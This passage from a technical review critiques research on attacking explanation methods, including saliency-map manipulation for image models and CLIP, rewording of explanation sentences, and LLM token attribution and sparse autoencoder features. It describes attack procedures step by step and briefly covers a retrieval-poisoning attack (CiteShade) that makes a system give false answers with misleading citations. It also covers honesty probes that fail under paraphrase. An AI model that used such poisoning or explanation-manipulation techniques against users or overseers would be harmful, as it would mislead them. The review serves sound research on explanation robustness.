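They also computed maps with the other methods on the scans they had altered to attack integrated gradients. For ResNet-152, the similarity to the target was 0.89 for the plain gradient and 0.76 for XRAI, but only 0.27 for SmoothGrad. The published values are the same for all five findings, so they are probably averages. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the scan, thus protected well against an attack on a different method, but much less well against an attack on SmoothGrad itself.

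Two radiologists then examined 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. If the task was to pick one image from each pair, guessing would have given 50%. This result is better evidence that the change is small than a similarity formula, because radiologists are trained to notice faint details in X-rays. The test did not measure whether a misleading map would change a diagnosis.

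The study's main measure is less convincing. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023) defines the prediction–saliency correlation as the correlation between how much a set of alterations changes the predictions and how much it changes the maps. On CheXpert, no method scored above 0.12 in the robustness test. But the attack in that test was designed to keep the predictions from changing, and when one of two quantities barely varies, the correlation is likely to be near zero however good the maps are. A correct map of the network that outputs the larger of two inputs would also score badly, because that map can flip while the output stays constant.

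Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without knowing how it worked inside. There they did the reverse, lowering the area under the ROC curve by 8.6% without affecting the saliency maps. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the map to check the prediction, but it doesn't show that the explanation is fragile.

### Attacks that see only outputs and maps

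An outside attacker is unlikely to have access to the gradients of a hospital's network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed in 2018 that a gradient-free search could distort a saliency map, but making the map match a chosen image is harder. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) did this with AttaXAI, an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs and explanation map.

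AttaXAI minimises nearly the same loss as the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues. Because it can't calculate the gradient of this loss, it estimates it from trials. In each round it adds many random noise patterns to the current image, asks the model for the output and map of each copy, and computes

estimated gradient = average of loss(x + noise) · noise / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Patterns that raise the loss get a large weight, so moving the image against this average lowers the loss. Unlike the white-box attacks, the method needs no softplus version of the network, because a noise pattern has a definite size and can carry the image across a corner where the map changes.

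Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested five explanation methods on four pre-trained networks, two for ImageNet and two for CIFAR-100, with 100 pairs of images for each combination. They report altered images that look virtually identical to the originals but have maps close to the target maps. The attack needs 50,000 queries per image, and each query must return a complete map. A service that limits queries, or shows users only a coarse picture of the map, would be much harder to attack this way.

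### Blending in a rival class

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, removed the search altogether. Their attack, eXIAA, alters the image in a single step:

1. Run the original image through the classifier and note the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. If the picture shows a dog, this might be "cat".
2. From a collection of cat pictures, take the one that the classifier labels "cat" with the most confidence.
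3. Compute that picture's explanation, using the method under attack, and select a share of its highest positive scores, for instance the top 10%.
4. At those positions only, mix a little of the cat picture into the dog picture: new value = (1 − α) · dog + α · cat.

With α = 0.03, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the dog picture and 50 in the cat picture becomes 195.5. No value can change by more than 3% of the range, which is just under the 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed. At α = 0.15, the highest setting in the experiments, a value can change by as much as 38 levels. Pesce and colleagues describe the upper end of their range as "quite visible".

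They attacked ImageNet pictures on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The explanation methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference images. They measured the sum of the absolute changes in all scores, as a percentage of the sum of the original scores, and compared the attack with random noise. The table gives the results for α = 0.03:

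| Network and method | Top 1%: attack | Top 1%: noise | Top 10%: attack | Top 10%: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 25% | 22% | 49% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 12% | 15% | 38% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16, gradient | 22% | 9% | 50% | 24% |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 26% | 11% | 72% | 32% |

The attack did more than twice as much damage as noise on the transformer but only slightly more on ResNet-18, where it did less for DeepLIFT SHAP at the smallest setting. Pesce and colleagues report similar patterns for integrated gradients, with the damage growing as α and the share of positions rise, then levelling off. In all four top-10% experiments in the table, the attack changed the network's confidence in its label by only about one percentage point on average.

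However, noise changed the confidence even less, so the comparison is unequal. On ViT-B/16 with the top 10% of positions, noise at α = 0.09 changed the gradient maps by 52% and the confidence by 0.75 points, while the attack at α = 0.03 changed them by 50% and 0.75 points. For DeepLIFT SHAP, noise at α = 0.09 damaged the map slightly more than the attack at α = 0.03 and affected the confidence less. So for a given change in the prediction, noise works about as well as eXIAA. The attack's advantage must be that it needs a smaller α, but α is an imperfect guide to visibility, because at equal α the noisy images had higher structural similarity to the originals. Pesce and colleagues judged visibility by structural similarity and did not test it on people.

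The percentages also include changes in a map's overall size, which most users would not care about. Top-k intersection or a rank correlation would have shown how much of the change was only in size.

On CIFAR-10, mixing in pictures from the runner-up class always changed the explanations at least as much as mixing in pictures from the other classes. This suggests that evidence for a competing label has an effect beyond that of an arbitrary pattern. The changes may therefore be partly justified, because the altered picture contains a faint trace of the competing class, such as a cat, and a faithful saliency map might be expected to respond to it.

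### How CLIP compares an image with a caption

Image–text models take text as a second input. CLIP, the best-known of them, has one encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and another that does the same for a text. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that the embeddings of a matching image and caption would be close and those of other pairs far apart (Calixto, 2025, *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*). Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is calculated by rescaling each list to length 1, multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products.

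CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of several candidate captions and picking the most similar caption. It does not need training on the particular categories.

Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 32 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 grid. The network computes an embedding for each patch and one summary embedding for the whole image. A common explanation of the label "bench" compares each patch with the caption "bench":

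score of patch p = (embedding of patch p) · (embedding of the caption)

The CLIP map differs from the gradient maps in the earlier attacks, which are calculated from the score that determines the prediction. CLIP's label depends on the summary embedding, while the map depends on the patch embeddings, and training compares only the summary embedding with captions. A patch can therefore match "bench" without having contributed much to the label. The two outputs share most of the network's computation, but an attacker has some freedom to change one without changing the other.

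### X-Shift

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attack these patch maps with a method called X-Shift. They describe it as the first systematic demonstration that an attacker can redirect CLIP's explanations while preserving its predictions. In one example, the aim is to move the heat map from a bench to its surroundings while CLIP still recognises the bench.

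The attacker chooses a target caption, such as "ground", and changes the image to minimise a sum of four terms:

- **Explanation:** minus the average similarity between the target caption and the K patches that match it best, plus a weighted average of the same similarity over the other patches. Minimising this makes the target stand out in a few patches.
- **Label:** the usual classification error for the original label, computed from the summary embedding.
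- **Margin:** a penalty for every patch that does not match the target caption better than all other captions by a set amount.
- **Entropy:** Σ m_p · ln m_p, where m_p is patch p's share of the total after a softmax. Babadi and Karimipour include it to concentrate the map on a few patches.

After each step, the program keeps only the largest changes and undoes the rest.

As printed, the method would not work. With two patches, the entropy formula gives −0.69 when they have equal shares and 0 when one has the full share, so minimising it spreads the map out instead of concentrating it. The published update rule also moves the image in the direction that increases the total loss. These may be errors in the write-up rather than the code, but they make it hard to know which procedure produced the results.

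The attack is white-box in the ordinary sense, because it follows the model's gradients with respect to the image. Babadi and Karimipour call it grey-box because it does not modify the model or use its training data. Needing access to gradients is not much of an obstacle for CLIP, since anyone can download the weights.

They tested three versions of CLIP on ImageNet and on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index of the top k patches before and after the attack. This is stricter than top-k intersection. If 8 of 10 patches stay, top-k intersection is 0.8, but the Jaccard index is 0.67 because the two sets share 8 of 12 distinct patches. The last column of the table converts the Jaccard index to an approximate top-k intersection. Embedding similarity compares the summary embeddings before and after the attack.

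| Dataset and model | Embedding similarity | Overlap | Share of top patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 66% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 62% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 71% |
| Flickr30k, ViT-B/16 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 91% |
| Flickr30k, ViT-B/32 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 93% |
| Flickr30k, ViT-L/14 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 84% |
| MS-COCO, ViT-B/16 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 76% |
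| MS-COCO, ViT-B/32 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| MS-COCO, ViT-L/14 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 74% |

The attack displaced at most about 38% of the top patches, and on Flickr30k it left most of them in place. The largest changes were on ImageNet, but for two of the three models tested on it, the summary embedding also rotated by about 36°. CLIP's representation of the whole image had therefore changed, which makes a new map less surprising. The MS-COCO results are the best evidence of fragility, because about a quarter of the top patches changed while the embeddings stayed close to the originals.

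In these main results, Babadi and Karimipour report that no caption's probability moved by more than 0.004 on average, but they don't report what share of images kept their label. Such a small change doesn't prove that the label stayed the same, because in a separate comparison, ordinary attacks that did change the label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061.

A likely cause is that the formula for the label term leaves out a scaling step. CLIP normally divides the similarities by a small number, typically about 0.01, before the softmax. For two captions with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, this division gives probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. Without it, they are 51% and 49%, and even swapping the two similarities would change each probability by only 0.02.

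It is also unclear which concept's map the overlap describes. Babadi and Karimipour define it for the map of a "target concept". If that means the attacker's caption, the figures show that "ground" now matches different patches, but not that the explanation of "bench" has changed. Some of the published heat maps show attention moving away from the object, but the averages don't show how often this happens.

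The comparison with ordinary attacks on the label covers two examples, an aeroplane and a cat. X-Shift kept both labels and left map overlaps of 0.23 and 0.50. The other attacks changed the labels and moved the maps further, to overlaps between 0.06 and 0.38. However, they had 32 times the budget, 128 brightness levels instead of 4, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method damages maps more efficiently. An equal-budget test against random noise would show how much of X-Shift's effect comes from its objective.

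An experiment that removed parts of the attack's objective gives some reason to doubt that the explanation term helps. The overlap was 0.79 with the full objective, 0.82 with the explanation term alone and 0.72 without that term, so the map changed most when the objective did not target it. Babadi and Karimipour interpret these results as support for the explanation term, although they define a lower overlap as a stronger attack.

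Images altered to attack one version of CLIP had weaker effects on the others. Attacks on ViT-B/32 left an overlap of 0.63 on ViT-L/14, while attacks on ViT-L/14 left an overlap of 0.86 on ViT-B/32. Even when the attack targeted the model under test, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.77 to 0.84. The attacks therefore changed the order of the patches much less than many of the earlier attacks changed the order of pixels or words.

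Calixto measured how nine explanation methods for CLIP respond to small changes in the image, without using a purpose-built attack. Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery, two methods designed for CLIP, were the most stable. RISE and maps made from the model's attention weights were considerably less stable. RISE had done best in Anani and colleagues' certification experiments on ordinary classifiers, but those experiments tested a smoothed version of its maps. Some of RISE's instability may also come from its own random noise, as with LIME. The choice of method matters for CLIP too, so a result for patch maps can't be assumed to hold for all explanations of the model.

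Both sets of experiments changed only the image. An attacker could also reword the caption, using the word substitutions from attacks on text classifiers to target a saliency map over pixels.

### When the explanation is a sentence

Some models generate written explanations for their predictions. NLX-GPT, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a small language model, predicts the activity in a photograph and then generates a sentence justifying that prediction. In 2023, Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, in *Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations*, tried to change the sentence while keeping the predicted activity the same.

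These attacks alter colours instead of adding faint noise. One version picks new colours at random for different regions of an image, but leaves people unchanged and keeps the sky, water and vegetation within plausible colour ranges. It makes up to 1,000 attempts per image. Other versions apply photo filters that change properties such as contrast, saturation and sharpness. All of them need only the model's outputs.

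Top-k intersection doesn't apply to sentences, so Baia and colleagues compared sentence embeddings, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. "He is standing on a bridge with a backpack on his back" scores 0.97 against a reworded version of itself and 0.69 against a sentence about a man in a field with a frisbee. To choose a threshold, they asked 11 people to rate 90 pairs of explanations, and they counted two explanations as different if they scored below 0.85. The raters had mostly called pairs just below this threshold "somehow similar", so some of the attacks counted as successful only mildly reworded the explanation.

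On the 1,829 test photographs for which the model named the right activity, the attacks had these success rates:

| Attack | Same activity, different explanation | Different activity, similar explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random recolouring | 74% | 65% |
| Filters on the whole image | 78% | 63% |
| Filters on selected regions | 67% | 51% |
| Whole image, penalised for visible change | 49% | 48% |
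| Selected regions, penalised for visible change | 52% | 43% |

The middle column corresponds to a fragile explanation, except that the change to the image can be large, because recolouring has no perturbation budget. Anyone who saw both pictures would notice the difference. Baia and colleagues wanted the altered photographs to look natural on their own, which is enough if the victim never sees the original. They checked this with automatic quality scores, which fell only slightly, and left testing with human viewers to future work.

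The attacks in the two bottom rows come closer to the original definition because they were also designed to keep the picture similar. They still changed the explanation in about half of the photographs. But a visible change of colour or lighting can justify a different explanation. A photograph also usually supports several true explanations of the same activity, and a person asked twice might not give the same one. To show that the new explanation is misleading, a test would have to check whether it is still true of the picture, which can't be determined by measuring its similarity to the old one.

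## Large language models, 2024 to 2026

A classifier returns one label, so a test can check that the label stays the same and then compare two saliency maps. A large language model that writes text has no single label to check, because it predicts one token at a time from the text so far. Each prediction has its own saliency map, so a 200-word answer has a few hundred of them.

### Which output a map explains

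The probability of a response y₁, y₂, …, y_n to a prompt x is a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_{n−1})

Every token the model writes is an output of one step and an input to all later ones. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that token scores therefore have no fixed meaning. Someone has to specify which quantity they explain, which tokens stay fixed and which tokens may receive a score. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Integrated gradients can give three different maps:

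- If the prompt and the French words so far may all receive scores, most of the score for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one.
- If only the prompt may receive scores, "black" gets the highest score for "noir".
- If the map explains the whole French sentence, each prompt token's score covers its contribution to all four French words together.

Nguyen measured the first kind of map on 120 factual questions, using the language model OLMoE. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%. Such a map correctly shows what helped to predict the next token, but not how a source document shaped a statement. Someone debugging a false statement in a summary could therefore wrongly conclude that the source document hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

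A fragility test has to make the same choices for both maps, which is hard when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) propose explaining such a model's final answer by scoring parts of its written reasoning. But a slightly different prompt can lead to entirely different reasoning, even if the answer is the same. The two maps then score different sentences, so a rank correlation cannot compare them position by position.

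### Same words, same probabilities or same meaning

For a language model, the condition that the prediction stays the same could mean that the response must contain the same words. This is easy to check, but many language models choose each token partly at random, so even an unaltered prompt can produce several responses. A tester can avoid this by always taking the most probable token. The model's probabilities can still change greatly while the words stay the same, for example if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.51.

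A stricter test would also require the probabilities to stay nearly the same. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains a response through the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. This sum is convenient to explain with a saliency map, but it is a poor check on whether the output has changed, because small differences add up. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.90 and a new prompt raises each one to 0.91, the probability of the whole response triples. A limit on the change per token would make more sense.

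That limit can't be zero. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that running the same prompt twice on a graphics processor can give slightly different probabilities. The processor may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

The loosest option is to require only that the two responses have the same meaning. "21 yards" and "His shortest field goal was 21 yards" answer a question equally well, but they have different tokens, so their saliency maps differ. Someone also has to judge whether two responses mean the same thing, and the sentence encoders used in the attacks on text classifiers were unreliable at this.

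A fragility test can avoid the problem by keeping the original response and computing its probability given each prompt. Nguyen recommends this method for testing whether a map of a whole response is faithful. Both maps then explain the same response, but the model might no longer write that response when given the altered prompt, so the test would also have to check that the model still produces it.

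A model may compute the same answer in different ways. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that two rewrites of a prompt can both change a model's internal activations a lot while only one changes the answer. If the saliency map changes but the answer doesn't, the new map may therefore correctly describe a new computation, as it may for a classifier.

Most of these difficulties disappear when the model gives a one-word answer. A language model that labels a film review "positive" or "negative" is in effect a text classifier, so researchers could attack its explanations by word substitution, much as they do with other text classifiers. They do not yet know how such attacks would affect saliency maps for longer responses.

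### How the methods score tokens

The gradient methods used for text classifiers also apply to large language models with few changes. *GrAInS* (2025) uses the same formulas but replaces the class score with the model's score for a chosen token.

Mixture-of-experts language models add a problem that the earlier image and text classifiers didn't have. A model such as OLMoE sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a small change in the input can change which ones it selects, which can make the output jump. A function that is 0 up to some point and 1 after it has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump, so integrated gradients adds up zeros and explains none of the change. Nguyen found that completeness was unreliable on OLMoE, and that the error shrank substantially when the selection stayed fixed along the path. The jumps could also make explanations fragile, because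 the curvature theorem assumes a smooth function, but Nguyen did not test this.

Ablation methods remove parts of the prompt and record how much less probable the original response becomes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a common version that works like LIME, predicting the probability of the original response, and it has the same sampling noise. The shortened prompts may also be unusual inputs for the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how improbable news items became after such edits. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, replacing words with a mask token made 86% to 98% of the items more improbable than 99% of the original items. For a fine-tuned version, the share was at most 1.5%, so the problem depends on the model's training.

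Ablating long prompts takes a lot of computation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) identifies long inputs and text outputs as the two main challenges in explaining these models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences, on the grounds that token scores are too noisy.

The third approach starts from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Averaging them over all heads works badly because the heads do different jobs. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the question was how long a player's shortest field goal was. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the source text, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated passages. Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head:

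score_i = Σ θ_h · (attention that head h pays to part i while the model writes the response)

Suppose two attention heads have weights θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1. The first gives part A an attention of 0.8 and part B 0.1, and the second gives A 0.1 and B 0.8. A simple average gives both parts 0.45, but AT2's weighted sum gives A 0.73 and B 0.17.

AT2 learns θ once per model, by fitting it to the effects of random ablations. Explaining a new response then requires no ablations, so the scores contain no new sampling noise, though they can still change if the attention weights change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 by checking whether removing high-scoring parts makes the response less probable, and whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. Both are tests of faithfulness, so a method could do well on them for two similar prompts and still give those prompts very different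 maps.

### What the 2025 and 2026 papers measured

Some papers that mention robustness measure something other than the stability of a saliency map. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one input token's embedding at a time and finds how much noise each token can take before the model predicts a different next token. It then uses the smallest of these amounts for all tokens. An input token's score is how much the predicted token's probability drops when that amount of noise is added to the input token's embedding.

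Noiser uses noise to compute a single map. The limit on the noise resembles the perturbation budget in an explanation attack, and the prediction also stays the same, but Ghasemi Madani and colleagues don't compare the maps of two prompts. They report that Noiser is more faithful than nine other methods, and that another language model can often predict the output from the highest-scoring words alone.

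Shilpika and colleagues define a token's score as

score_i = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator is the probability of the response averaged over every token that could stand in position i, with each token weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. If the response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual token and 0.2 on average, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A negative score means other tokens would, on average, have made the response more likely.

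They computed these scores for seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They then replaced each prompt token with plausible alternatives and counted how often the model still wrote exactly the same response. The response stayed the same less often when the replaced token had a large positive or negative score than when its score was near zero. This supports the scores' faithfulness and shows how stable the responses are. Replacing tokens with scores near zero would also be useful in a fragility test, because it often leaves the response intact. Such a test would require computing a second map after the replacement, which they did not do.

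Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, did compare maps. Their score for token i is

score_i = M_i · (½ · S_i + ½ · I_i)

M_i measures how much information can flow through the attention layers from a token to the predicted one. S_i uses the Hessian to measure curvature around the token's embedding. I_i measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. Two tests measured the stability of these scores on Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model. One added random noise to the embeddings and measured how much each score varied. The other converted sentences between active and passive voice and calculated the rank correlation between the scores of matching words.

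| Version of the score | Variation under noise | Correlation, active and passive |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| Attention flow only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Curvature only | 0.087 | 0.54 |
| Masking only | 0.022 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.91 is high for a change that reorders the whole sentence, and Pramanik and colleagues report that the other methods they tested did worse. The low values for curvature alone are consistent with the mathematics, because the Hessian doesn't limit how fast it can change, and their proof of stability has to assume such a limit.

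The noise figures are harder to interpret because, like the Lipschitz estimates for image maps, they depend on the scale of the scores. Neither measure requires the model's output to stay the same. Both use random or natural changes, so they don't measure how much damage a search for the worst change could do.

Pramanik and colleagues also varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Quality scores for HETA's maps changed by less than 1%, compared with 2% to 5% for most other methods. But two maps of equal quality can differ a lot, so this result is weak evidence about fragility.

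*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tested a smaller change, adding one token to the end of each of ten prompts, and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If both sets were the same size, about 77%, 62% and 61% of the important tokens stayed important. The index doesn't compare the models' responses, some of which may also have changed. gSMILE estimates its scores from altered copies of the prompt, so some of the difference may be noise, as with LIME.

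*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) looks for the parts of a conversation that led to an unsafe reply. In one experiment, it paraphrased the user's messages, left the assistant's messages unchanged, including the reply to be explained, and checked the attributions against labelled evidence. The F1 score, which combines the share of the evidence found with the share of the findings that were correct, fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for whole messages but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for shorter passages. However, the model might not have written the same replies to the paraphrased messages.

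Explanations can also be unstable when the model changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) computed attention-based scores for the same ten sentences with ten variants of a model, and the average rank correlation between variants was 0.64. This is not fragility under the four conditions, because the model changed while the input stayed the same.

### When a prompt repeats itself

Prompts for language models often contain the same information twice, for example in two retrieved documents. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that rewording or reordering such material can change saliency scores unpredictably without changing the output. They propose a score called RISE, which is unrelated to the image method of the same name. For each part of the prompt, it measures the information about the next token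 that only that part provides, then divides this by the total over all parts.

They present two results about redundant text. First, if a prompt contains exact duplicates, each copy gets a score of zero because the other already provides the same information. Second, adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged.

These results contradict each other. Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Answer in French" once, with a positive score. If an exact copy is added, the first result implies that the original's score falls to zero, while the second implies that it stays the same, because the copy adds no information. The first result follows from the definition, so the second must be false as stated.

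The explanation in this example is also fragile. Repeating the instruction that determines the language need not change the response, yet the instruction is then scored as irrelevant instead of important. Removing one part at a time has the same problem, since the model still answers in French when either copy is gone. SHAP would instead divide the credit between the copies. Sengupta and colleagues report that RISE was more stable than ablation methods in experiments with redundant prompts and retrieved documents, so its practical version may handle duplicates better than the exact formula does.

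### No direct attack on token scores

As of early December 2026, no published attack appears to search for a small prompt change that disrupts a text-writing model's token scores but keeps its response the same. The experiments on noise, paraphrases and added tokens are the closest substitutes, but none searches for the worst case.

*CiteShade* (2026) studies a related attack on systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. The attacker controls one of the documents and tries to make the system give a false answer while citing a trusted document that doesn't support it. A citation is a kind of explanation, and here it misleads the reader about where a statement came from. But the attack also changes the answer, and a citation is part of the text the model writes, not a score computed from gradients or ablations.

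The lack of attacks doesn't show that the explanations are stable. The lack of an agreed meaning for "same output" may be a bigger obstacle to attacks than the computation required, since anyone designing an attack would have to choose a meaning. A word-by-word search on a short text needs about 100 explanations with 50 ablations each, or 5,000 short computations, so computation is probably not the main obstacle.

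### Changing one token and comparing active features

The most systematic search on a language model's explanations used a different kind of explanation. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a short list of active features. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the features are

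z = φ(W · h + b)

where φ sets most entries to zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate each remaining feature and give it a label, such as a topic or a tone.

Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their texts were news headlines, film-review sentences, harmful requests, and sentences about art and science. They added the phrase "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features at the end, which should reflect what the text is about. Then they replaced or added a single token and calculated the overlap, the share of originally active features that stayed active.

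| Change | Overlap with the original features | Selected strong features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| One token, chosen to do the most damage | Roughly 20% to 30% | About 90% |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 66% to 73% | None |

The first row gives the main results for the larger Gemma model on harmful requests. Li and colleagues found similar trends for the other models and texts. The two columns in that row come from separate searches, one aimed at the whole list and the other at one feature at a time. The second row gives averages over 50 versions of each text, in which another language model chose the synonyms.

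For the larger models, Li and colleagues paired each text with an unrelated one and kept only pairs that shared less than 30% of their active features. An overlap of 20% to 30% after the worst one-token change therefore means that a text had about as little in common with its original version as with a text on a different subject.

Even without a search, the synonyms removed about 30% of the active features, but none of the strongest ones that Li and colleagues had selected. The lost features must have been mostly weaker, and some may have been close to the threshold below which φ sets them to zero. If that threshold is 1, a feature that falls from 1.02 to 0.98 leaves the list and counts as a complete loss in the overlap. Top-k intersection exaggerates small changes in the same way. But this effect can't explain the worst-case results, because those searches also switched off most of the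 strongest features.

### Whether the model's own state stayed the same

Li and colleagues conclude that a tiny change to the input can alter a sparse autoencoder's features without much effect on the language model. If this is right, the fragility comes from the autoencoder. Their main evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input. Each probe detected one property, such as whether a headline was about business. After the one-token changes, the probes' miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several cases did not rise.

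This result is informative because probes can be fragile too. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested probes that separated honest from dishonest internal states almost perfectly on the original questions. On paraphrased questions, their area under the ROC curve fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues' probes still worked after the wording changed, although the change was smaller.

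Still, a probe that keeps detecting "business" is much weaker evidence than an unchanged output. A headline can go from reporting a merger to reporting a bankruptcy and still be about business. A linear probe also measures only one direction among the thousands in which the activations can change. The activations h must have changed, because the formula for z always gives the same features for the same h. Measuring how far h moved, or comparing the model's next-token probabilities, would test the conclusion more directly. Li and colleagues did look at some of the summaries the models wrote after the added phrase. The summaries rarely contained the new tokens, but they sometimes differed.

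The change to the input isn't tiny either. The texts typically had 5 to 30 tokens, so one token was 3% to 20% of the text. For comparison, *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) changed one symbol in a string of about 100 zeros, or about 1% of the input, and found that every model it tested still predicted the same next token. However, that input was also much simpler.

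Changing one token can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "the film is now good" becomes "the film is not good". Li and colleagues assume that texts with few differing tokens have similar meanings, and their search didn't require the new token to be a synonym, whereas the attacks on text classifiers did. The gap between the two rows of the table could therefore come from the search, the freedom to change the meaning, or both. A search restricted to synonyms would help to separate the two causes.

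A list of active features differs from a saliency map in that it describes the model's state after reading a text, so it should change when the text does. If a headline is changed from being about a bank to being about an insurer, a feature for banks should switch off, even if the model's next word stays the same.
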